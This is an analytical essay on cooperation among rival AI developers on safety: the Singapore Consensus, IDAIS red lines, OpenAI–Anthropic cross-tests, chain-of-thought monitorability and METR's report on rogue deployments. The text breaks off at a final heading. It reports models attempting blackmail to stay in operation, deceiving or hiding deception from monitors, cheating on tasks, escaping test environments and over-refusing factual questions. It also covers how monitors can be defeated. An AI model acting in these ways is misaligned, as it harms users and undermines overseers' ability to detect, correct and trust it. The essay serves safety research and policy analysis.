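In 2025, a planning committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep the points on which diverse researchers broadly agreed. The organisers of the 2026 edition updated the list of priorities in much the same way.

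Neither Tegmark and colleagues nor Casper and Mindermann describe a vote, a count of how many participants supported each topic, or a record of dissent. The people named at the front of the document are conference participants who contributed to the process, which is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature. Readers can't tell how many participants thought a given topic was a waste of money, or which topics were dropped from the draft because somebody objected.

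The method also made agreement likely. OpenAI's researchers are unlikely to object much to a draft that already contains OpenAI's research agenda, and participants could add priorities without removing anyone else's. The 2026 edition presents priorities in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety and mental health, without ranking the areas against one another. Anyone with a fixed research budget would have to decide how much to spend on loss of control compared with, say, sexual deepfakes, and the participants would probably have disagreed about that. The organisers could have learned a lot by asking each participant to divide an imaginary $100 million among the seven areas and publishing the spread of answers.

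### Who took part, and for whom they spoke

Two people from Anthropic contributed to the 2026 edition, along with one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The four Chinese companies were new. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, and none came from a large commercial developer. No developer from mainland China reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the Singapore Consensus gave staff at Chinese companies a part in a shared assessment that they hadn't had in that report.

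None of the contributors spoke for their employers. Both editions carry a notice that contributors' views are "in their individual capacities" and don't necessarily reflect those of their organisations. One researcher each from OpenAI and Huawei contributed, but that doesn't mean the two companies agree on research priorities, and neither has to follow the document.

The 2026 list includes nobody from xAI, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. (The 2025 list included Dan Hendrycks under xAI, which he advised, but in 2026 he appears under the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he directs.) The absence of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai is awkward because they release models that anyone can download and modify, and Casper and Mindermann put the safety of such models among the most urgent topics. The United States government is also absent, although the British and EU bodies that test or regulate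 AI were represented, as was a think tank under China's industry ministry.

### What rivals can afford to share

The case for expecting competitors to work together on this list rests on what the organisers call "areas of mutual interest", meaning research or information that a developer would gain from sharing, even with a rival. Tegmark and colleagues compare these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share despite competing. They reason that no company or country benefits from an AI incident, because it harms everyone. Casper and Mindermann go further and write that agreeing on research directions and sharing much of what researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost".

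The risks of cooperation depend heavily on the topic. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which the 2026 edition cites for the idea, examines four ways cooperation could backfire. Joint safety research might speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in something both sides use.

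A common definition of an "AI incident" does well on all four. The parties only write down what they already know, and none of them needs access to another's model. Each can then compare its own records with the others'. The main danger is that companies and states will try to shape the definition in their own favour, as they have long tried to do with technical standards.

Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon is much harder to share. To judge a model's answers, the testers need to know which details would help an attacker, and governments keep some of those details secret. A joint test could leak them. The results could also show a rival where a country's defences are weak. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols, and methods for verifying claims about AI systems, are easier to cooperate on than evaluations or shared infrastructure,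 though they don't advise against attempting the latter two.

The Singapore documents seem a little too optimistic about cooperation on risk evaluations. Tegmark and colleagues list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation, and the 2026 edition makes studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker a priority for biological and chemical security. Those studies may well deserve funding, but rivals will find it hard to conduct them jointly.

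Bucknall and colleagues were writing about states. Companies have a further reason to withhold safety research, because some of it also improves their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and that also improved performance. The 2026 edition covers many similar areas of research. Casper and Mindermann describe unreliable agents as a leading obstacle to businesses adopting them, so the first developer to solve that problem will have something to sell. A developer could sincerely agree that agent reliability is a top priority and still keep all its results to itself.

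### Wanting the same study at very different odds

Even perfect agreement on the list would reveal little about how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that some hazard, if real, will cost a company $10 billion, and that a safeguard costing $500 million would prevent the loss entirely. The company buys the safeguard if it puts the chance of the hazard above 5%. Now someone offers a study that is certain to give the right answer. The most the company should pay for it is

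- chance of hazard × ($10 billion − $500 million), if the company would otherwise go without the safeguard;
- (1 − chance of hazard) × $500 million, if it would otherwise buy the safeguard.

| Company's estimate of the hazard | What it does without the study | Most it should pay for the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | Goes without the safeguard | $4.75 million |
| 1% | Goes without the safeguard | $95 million |
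| 30% | Buys the safeguard | $350 million |
| 99% | Buys the safeguard | $5 million |

The company that puts the probability of the hazard at 1% and the one that puts it at 30% would both pay $50 million for the study. The first wants to know if it has missed something, and the second hopes to avoid spending $500 million for nothing. Both could support the same research topic in Singapore equally strongly. Support for research isn't a reliable sign of worry either, because a company that is 99% sure of the hazard values the study about as little as one that has almost ruled it out.

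The companies behave differently until the results arrive. The company at 1% carries on without the safeguard for as long as the study takes, even if that is three years. A shared research agenda can therefore suit a company that wants to postpone a decision. Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, warned in earlier work that industries use calls for more evidence to delay decisions.

Researchers who interpret the same incidents differently can still support the same research. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They did so after models had escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who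 shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Better methods of confining agents, one of the 2026 priorities, would be useful on either view, so LeCun and Bengio could both support that research while still disagreeing about how likely AI is to escape human control.

The best defence of the Consensus is that agreed measurements could later bring companies' estimates of a hazard's probability closer together. If the doubtful company accepts in advance that a certain test result is three times as likely when the hazard is real, two independent results of that kind would raise its estimate from 1% to about 8%, which is past the point where it should buy the safeguard. The dull parts of the list, such as repeatable measurement and clearly defined risk thresholds, matter because they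 would let a sceptic and a pessimist agree on what a test result means.

Two companies that accept the topic "Assess capabilities that undermine human control" may still each design an experiment that the other finds unconvincing. They would need to agree on the task, the model's permissions and the meaning of each outcome before anyone ran the experiment. This is harder when models can recognise a test, and the 2026 list includes evaluations that work even then. Casper and Mindermann still describe the assessment of loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, so the measurements that might establish how likely that hazard is don't exist yet.

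### Red lines instead of research topics

Many of the same scientists have signed far bolder statements elsewhere. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings begun in October 2023 by Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

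The best known, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a meeting in Beijing. The signatories held that no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
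- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability, so a model could cross them in a laboratory before harming anyone. The signatories wanted developers to be responsible for proving that their systems wouldn't cross the lines, and governments to register the largest training runs. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

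Later statements have described the current situation and what is likely to happen. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants declared that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. At the fifth dialogue, in London, they warned that on current trends, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The prediction has no probability attached, but unlike anything in the Singapore list, it can turn out to be wrong, and people should be able to judge whether it came true by the summer of 2027.

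The bolder texts have attracted fewer people from the companies. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories up to 2025, who include a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, ByteDance's head of research and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The organisers may not have invited anyone from those three companies. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a broader appeal for red lines in September 2025, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

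In principle, a red line should be easy for a sceptic to accept. A developer that believes there is a 1% chance of its model ever copying itself unaided thinks it gives up very little by promising to stop if that happens. It can therefore make the same promise as a more worried developer without agreeing on the odds. But the promise only has force if they also agree on a test for when a model has crossed the line, and that depends on the sort of measurement research on the Singapore list. Tegmark and colleagues listed the development of technical red lines as a topic in 2025, and the 2026 edition has a similar entry on loss of control.

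### Money and practice

The clearest sign that the Singapore Consensus has affected funding is one sentence in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, where Teo (2026) said that the host government was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She didn't name the funders, the sums or the projects. She also announced a Singaporean scheme to accredit independent AI testers, which fits the Consensus's interest in outside audits. Singapore might well have set it up anyway, because she said it was a response to companies that wanted to know which testers they could trust.

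Rival companies jointly fund safety research, but it isn't clear that the Singapore Consensus is the reason. Leading developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million in late 2023, before the Consensus (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). In March 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute awarded £27 million to 60 alignment projects. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers and mentions no link to the Consensus. Amazon contributed although it had nobody on either Singapore list, so companies can evidently support joint research without taking part in the Consensus.

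There appears to be no public example of a developer changing a test, a threshold or a release because of either Singapore document. The companion report collected practices that companies had already adopted, so the companies mostly influenced the report rather than the reverse.

The IDAIS statements have had little visible effect on company conduct either. Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, but his company, now called Z.ai, still had no published safety framework of its own in June 2026. Developers have also approached the red line on cyberattacks, as OpenAI's disclosure about Astra showed. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Staff of the think tank under China's industry ministry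 later signed the Shanghai statement. These contacts might have contributed to China's official warnings about loss of control, but nobody has documented a connection.

Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have avoided many recent harmful incidents with existing methods, but lacked the incentives and accountability to do so. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual images of children fairly mature. The obstacles are getting companies to adopt common standards and building safeguards that users can't easily remove.

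## Research that rival AI companies have done together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other test its models and publish the results, in what OpenAI called the first major exercise of its kind. This was a much bigger step than supporting a research topic, which requires a company to give up almost nothing.

### The cross-tests of summer 2025

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can also do this, and usually did in OpenAI's tests. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings together that August.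 OpenAI (2025) reported on the Claude models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* unofficially summarizes Anthropic's report on the OpenAI models.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main subjects | Obeying the right instructions, resisting manipulation, factual errors, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
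| Method | Mostly fixed sets of prompts, plus 13 simulated jobs for agents | Automated investigators built on Claude, plus hand-built fictional scenarios |
| Overall result | Almost no difference between the companies on scheming | o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures; the other OpenAI models more willing to help with misuse |
| Known source of bias | OpenAI built most of the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models | Claude did much of the scoring, and the test format may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models |

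OpenAI designed the simulated jobs with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and counted how often the model misbehaved or lied about it afterwards. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often. Letting a model reason in writing didn't reliably help, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned.

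Anthropic's automated investigators examined each model 50 times, in investigations of about 100 turns each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or planning attacks. All the models sometimes flattered users and even endorsed their delusions, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. All of them would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Anthropic still wrote that it was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of these models.

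The most credible findings are those that embarrassed the company reporting them. Anthropic's own tests, largely scored by its own model, ranked a competitor's model above its flagship. A comparison biased in Anthropic's favor would be unlikely to produce that result, so even readers who distrust the company have reason to believe it. OpenAI also reported a finding against its own interest. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on a test of resistance to manipulation, but OpenAI staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automated grader, which had marked down tactful refusals, especially Claude's.

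The exercise couldn't bring the companies' risk estimates together because neither company produced one. OpenAI wanted to know which kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, and said it was not trying to estimate how likely that behaviour was in the real world. It also found that some models recognised they were being tested.

### Refusals and wrong answers

The companies' ideas of safety differed most clearly in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI asked the models questions about real people and other facts without giving them web access. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more made-up ones. On a second set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models.

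If that ratio is the same, the choice between the models depends on how bad a wrong answer is. One simple way to score them is

score = right answers − penalty × wrong answers

where a refusal counts as zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each get 40% of the questions they attempt right. The cautious model attempts 30 questions out of 100 and the bold one attempts 90.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model (12 right, 18 wrong) | Bold model (36 right, 54 wrong) |
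| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | −18 |

The bold model scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below two thirds, and the cautious model scores higher if it is above. More testing would measure the rates of right and wrong answers more precisely, but it wouldn't determine the correct penalty, which might be low for a pub quiz and very high for a drug dose. OpenAI agrees that an unsure model should refuse rather than give a wrong answer, but it thought refusals made Claude less useful, so the companies seem to differ over how much caution is justified. OpenAI also noted that models do so well on these questions with web search that the test becomes almost trivial, so the result matters less in practice than the 70% figure suggests.

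Anthropic, meanwhile, found that o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. The two findings are compatible, because declining to guess somebody's birth date is different from declining an odd but harmless request. But both companies could call their findings "refusal rates", and a customer comparing the two reports might conclude that one is wrong.

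In a larger study, participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to write more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two principles it is supposed to follow. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also responded very differently to many of these scenarios, and sometimes models from the same company did too. Some apparent disagreement between companies about safety may therefore come from vagueness in the documents that tell models how to behave.

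### What the companies learned, and the second round that didn't happen

OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests confirmed the relative strength of its reasoning models and identified weaknesses that "generally align" with its existing research priorities, such as flattery and help with misuse. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which improved in both areas, before the findings came out, so the exercise seems to have increased its confidence in its plans more than it changed them. OpenAI still valued Anthropic's stranger scenarios because they tested its models in situations its staff hadn't prioritised. Anthropic learned that its models refused far more factual questions than OpenAI's and that reasoning made Opus 4 behave worse in some tests.

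In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic used automated investigators, while OpenAI relied mostly on fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. OpenAI could have picked up the idea from Anthropic, but auditing of this kind was spreading anyway.

The companies don't appear to have repeated the exercise. They came close in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the terms relayed by the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a legally binding agreement would have had each company test the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and keep none of the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it for unknown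 reasons.

Ehsan suggests that such a deal is hard to sign because a company that lets a rival probe its model reveals where the model breaks, and the rival could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. There is also a legal risk. Elon Musk, who favours cross-testing, argued that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Musk meant this as a reason the tests would work, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid them. The first company to join would take on a written record of warnings that companies staying out would not have. A law requiring every company to take part would remove that difference.

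The competitive argument is weaker for models already on sale, because rivals can buy access to them like anyone else. Researchers already study such models without a joint agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team including Anthropic staff and a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes new failures in frontier models acting as agents, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A formal exchange adds relaxed safeguards, help from the other company and an expectation that both will publish. It would add much more if it covered unreleased models, because a company has evidence about its own that rivals lack.

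Musk proposed in July 2026 that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. By September, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, quoted in Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Lehane thought the companies could do this without an exemption from competition law. The three companies have not published any joint results from this work.

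### Keeping written reasoning readable

In the 2025 exercise, researchers read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly, while Opus 4 often avoided any mention of deception even as it deceived. An overseer who relies on chains of thought would therefore find it easier to detect deception by o3.

In July 2025, while the tests were under way, researchers from several rival companies published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on preserving this kind of oversight. They give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may be informative. First, nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence for each piece of text it produces. For a long enough calculation, the model has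 to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, but this is a weaker basis for oversight because training could remove the habit.

The arrangement is fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the reasoning drift away from readable language, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less honest. Newer designs might let models do long calculations without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

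- develop standard ways to measure how well overseers can monitor a model through its reasoning;
- publish the results, with their limitations, in the document that accompanies each model;
- take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it, for instance by going back to an earlier version if readability has declined.

These requests give developers a lot of discretion. A company may accept slightly less readable reasoning if the same training makes the model much better behaved. A company that adopts a design with unreadable reasoning need only consider the loss of readability and explain its decision. Korbak and colleagues also warned that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

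The paper has 41 authors, including 11 from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, and one each from Meta and Amazon. Among them are Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, the founder of a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer signed it. As with the Singapore Consensus, the authors gave their own views, not necessarily those of their institutions.

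Developers have since done part of what the paper asked. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, looked for four indicators: whether a model's reasoning reads naturally, whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much access to the reasoning helps the monitor. None of the three companies disclosed all four, but each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer. Reporting them is evidently feasible, so the gaps probably reflect what each company chose to measure or publish.

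Those gaps make cooperation harder. A developer that gives up a more efficient but less readable design falls behind if its rivals adopt it, so each has more reason to avoid the design if it can see that the others are avoiding it too. The audit makes a similar case that disclosure would help companies coordinate. When each company reports different indicators, nobody can tell which companies are letting readability decline.

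Later findings suggest that careful training may not be enough. In November 2026, an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace monitoring written reasoning.

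This changes what an agreement would have to cover. The 2025 paper mostly concerned choices that a developer could avoid, such as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good. If ordinary gains in capability also reduce a model's need for written reasoning, a company might follow all of the paper's advice and still become unable to monitor its models this way. Preventing that could mean limiting capability itself, and the researchers from rival companies never agreed to anything so demanding.

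### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the American government's new post-quantum encryption standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to these standards, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

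This is the clearest case so far of two rival developers recognising a hazard and responding to it in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the companies had also joined more than 100 others in an August open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. That letter called for "collective action", whereas the December statement committed each signatory to a specific change by a set date.

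It was easier for the companies to act alike because each had used its own models to find weaknesses, so neither had to rely on a competitor's claims about the hazard. Mathematics also leaves less room for argument than a staged test of a model's behaviour. Some attacks are easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a secret key. Results that only make an attack faster take expert work to confirm, but the experts agree on what they are trying to prove. In misalignment research, by contrast, two companies can agree on every fact about an experiment and still dispute what it means.

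Strong evidence also makes differences in values matter less. The two companies in the earlier example disagreed about what to do at a 5% chance of disaster, but they would both act at 95%.

A remedy was also available. The new standards existed and both companies intended to adopt them, so they only had to move faster. Adopting the standards protects a company's own systems even if its competitors do nothing, and it doesn't require anyone to delay a product. By contrast, a company that pauses a training run may lose its lead to a rival that carries on.

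The joint statement probably didn't cause the companies to bring their plans forward, since each had its own findings and the American government had publicly urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed that guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI might well have acted without ever speaking to each other.

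The two companies needed each other more for keeping the details secret, because if their findings overlapped, either could have undone the other's caution by publishing its methods. In July 2026, Anthropic openly described attacks on two other cryptographic schemes in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but those attacks affected no systems in use. This time both companies are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, after consulting closely with the government about what to disclose and when. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards work much better if both companies have them, since an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards could otherwise use the other's model.

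The agreement did not extend to slowing AI down. The companies endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". Other companies and governments could share the companies' assessment of the danger but reach the opposite conclusion about how fast to build stronger models.

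### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Most of the regular exchange between American developers goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023, as Campus Technology reported in *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information that it covers:

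- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a prompt that gets the model to ignore its rules.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, along with clues about who is responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared information, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update also describes guidance and test data, developed through an agreement among members, for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. Members planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other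 frontier developers.

Members have good reasons to share information about attacks. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, so the sender loses little by warning the others and could get a useful warning in return. It is less clear that they share bad news about how their own models tend to behave. The three categories include model capabilities, such as autonomy, but don't explicitly include evidence that a model deceives its overseers. A company that reports its own model's dishonesty also invites questions about why it trained the model that way, which it doesn't face when it reports being the victim of a hacker's new technique.

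The Forum's membership rules also limit what it can do about disagreement over hazards. Members must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks and be able to delay or suspend a release, according to a copy of the rules kept by the Longterm Wiki. These rules help keep out companies that would take information without sharing any. But a developer that doubts the risks has little reason to join, so it won't see the evidence that might change its mind.

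Outsiders can't judge how well the exchange works because the Forum keeps it confidential to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum hasn't published how many reports each member has filed or given an example of a report that changed a release. In a brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share more, which suggests that companies still withhold some information because of legal worries.

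### Selective sharing and personal signatures

In all of this work, companies decide which findings to share, and that selection can make even accurate results nearly uninformative. Suppose a safe model passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. A safe model is then about 5.8 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass three out of three independent tests. But if the company ran ten tests and published three that the model passed, the ratio falls to about 1.06, because even an unsafe model will pass at least three out of ten about 95% of the time. A reader who sees only the three passes can't tell which ratio applies without knowing how many tests the company ran.

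The 2025 exercise reduced this problem by letting a competitor choose the tests and publish the results. Some of the problem remained, because each company also decided which of its own tests to run, and both used only models that were already public. Readers have to take more of the cryptography statement on trust, because the companies are withholding the evidence. They have a good reason to withhold it, and they took their findings to a government with its own codebreakers. The Forum's members have given no outsider a comparable role in checking what they share with each other.

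Companies can't publish all their safety information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its own would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic's embedded evaluators can see what it withholds and publish their own conclusions. It still matters who controls publication. Under an older arrangement, Anthropic could veto or redact a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

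The other objection is that researchers who sign a paper don't bind their employers. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked developers to publish measurements on readable reasoning, and a year later none of the three companies had published the full set. The signatures still have some value, because a safety team can cite the paper when it argues against a training method, but a manager can overrule that team without breaking any promise. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the cryptography statement as companies and gave a deadline, so from the middle of 2027 anyone can ask whether they met it.

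## METR's risk assessment of four companies' internal models

In February and March 2026, four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let the outside evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models. METR is a nonprofit that also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, gives one judgement about all four companies.

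METR had nonpublic evidence, which most shared assessments lack. The International AI Safety Report relies mainly on published research, and in their 2025 cross-tests OpenAI and Anthropic used models that were already public. METR also examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies that develop them, which tests of released models can miss. Agents do significant engineering work there, sometimes using unreleased models, and any that misbehave are already on their developer's computers.

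### How private evidence became a public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, for notice and not for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

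No company could veto the public report. A favorable review is weaker evidence when the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from the company's internal report. A review based only on a company's own report can show whether its argument is coherent, but it can't reveal much about what the company left out.

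METR has also contradicted a company whose cooperation it needs. On 8 May, 11 days before the four-company report, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated AI research. METR thought Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to and free use of their models.

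### Means, motive and opportunity

The report is about "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the four companies could start one, and how well it would survive the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity, which closely match the three factors in the International AI Safety Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sets out the main findings and the evidence behind them:

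| | Question | Finding | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' information about how they used agents |
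| Motive | Might they attempt harmful actions? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to finish | Incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Overseers could probably catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. Monitoring systems had caught many real cases, but their quality varied and an attacker could defeat some of them | Facts about the models' design, companies' accounts of their monitoring, and a test inside Anthropic |

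METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The report's summary gives no probability for "plausibly". Two companies that put the chance at 2% and 40% could both accept the conclusion, so their agreement wouldn't show that their estimates had moved closer. The upper limit is more definite, and a company could test it with a drill in which staff try to find and stop a deployment that colleagues have planted.

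The evidence on motive should be harder for a sceptic to dismiss than most research on misalignment, because METR put little weight on staged demonstrations or benchmarks of how models tend to behave and relied more on what agents had done during real work. A company that rejects every contrived scenario still has to explain why agents cheat on real tasks. It can fairly reply that cheating to finish a task is very different from seeking power, and METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

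But an agent can do damage without wanting power. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, they were seeking information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR had already described this kind of motive in May. The breach is only one case, and it doesn't show whether agents with such motives would set up a deployment meant to last.

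### What a common assessor adds

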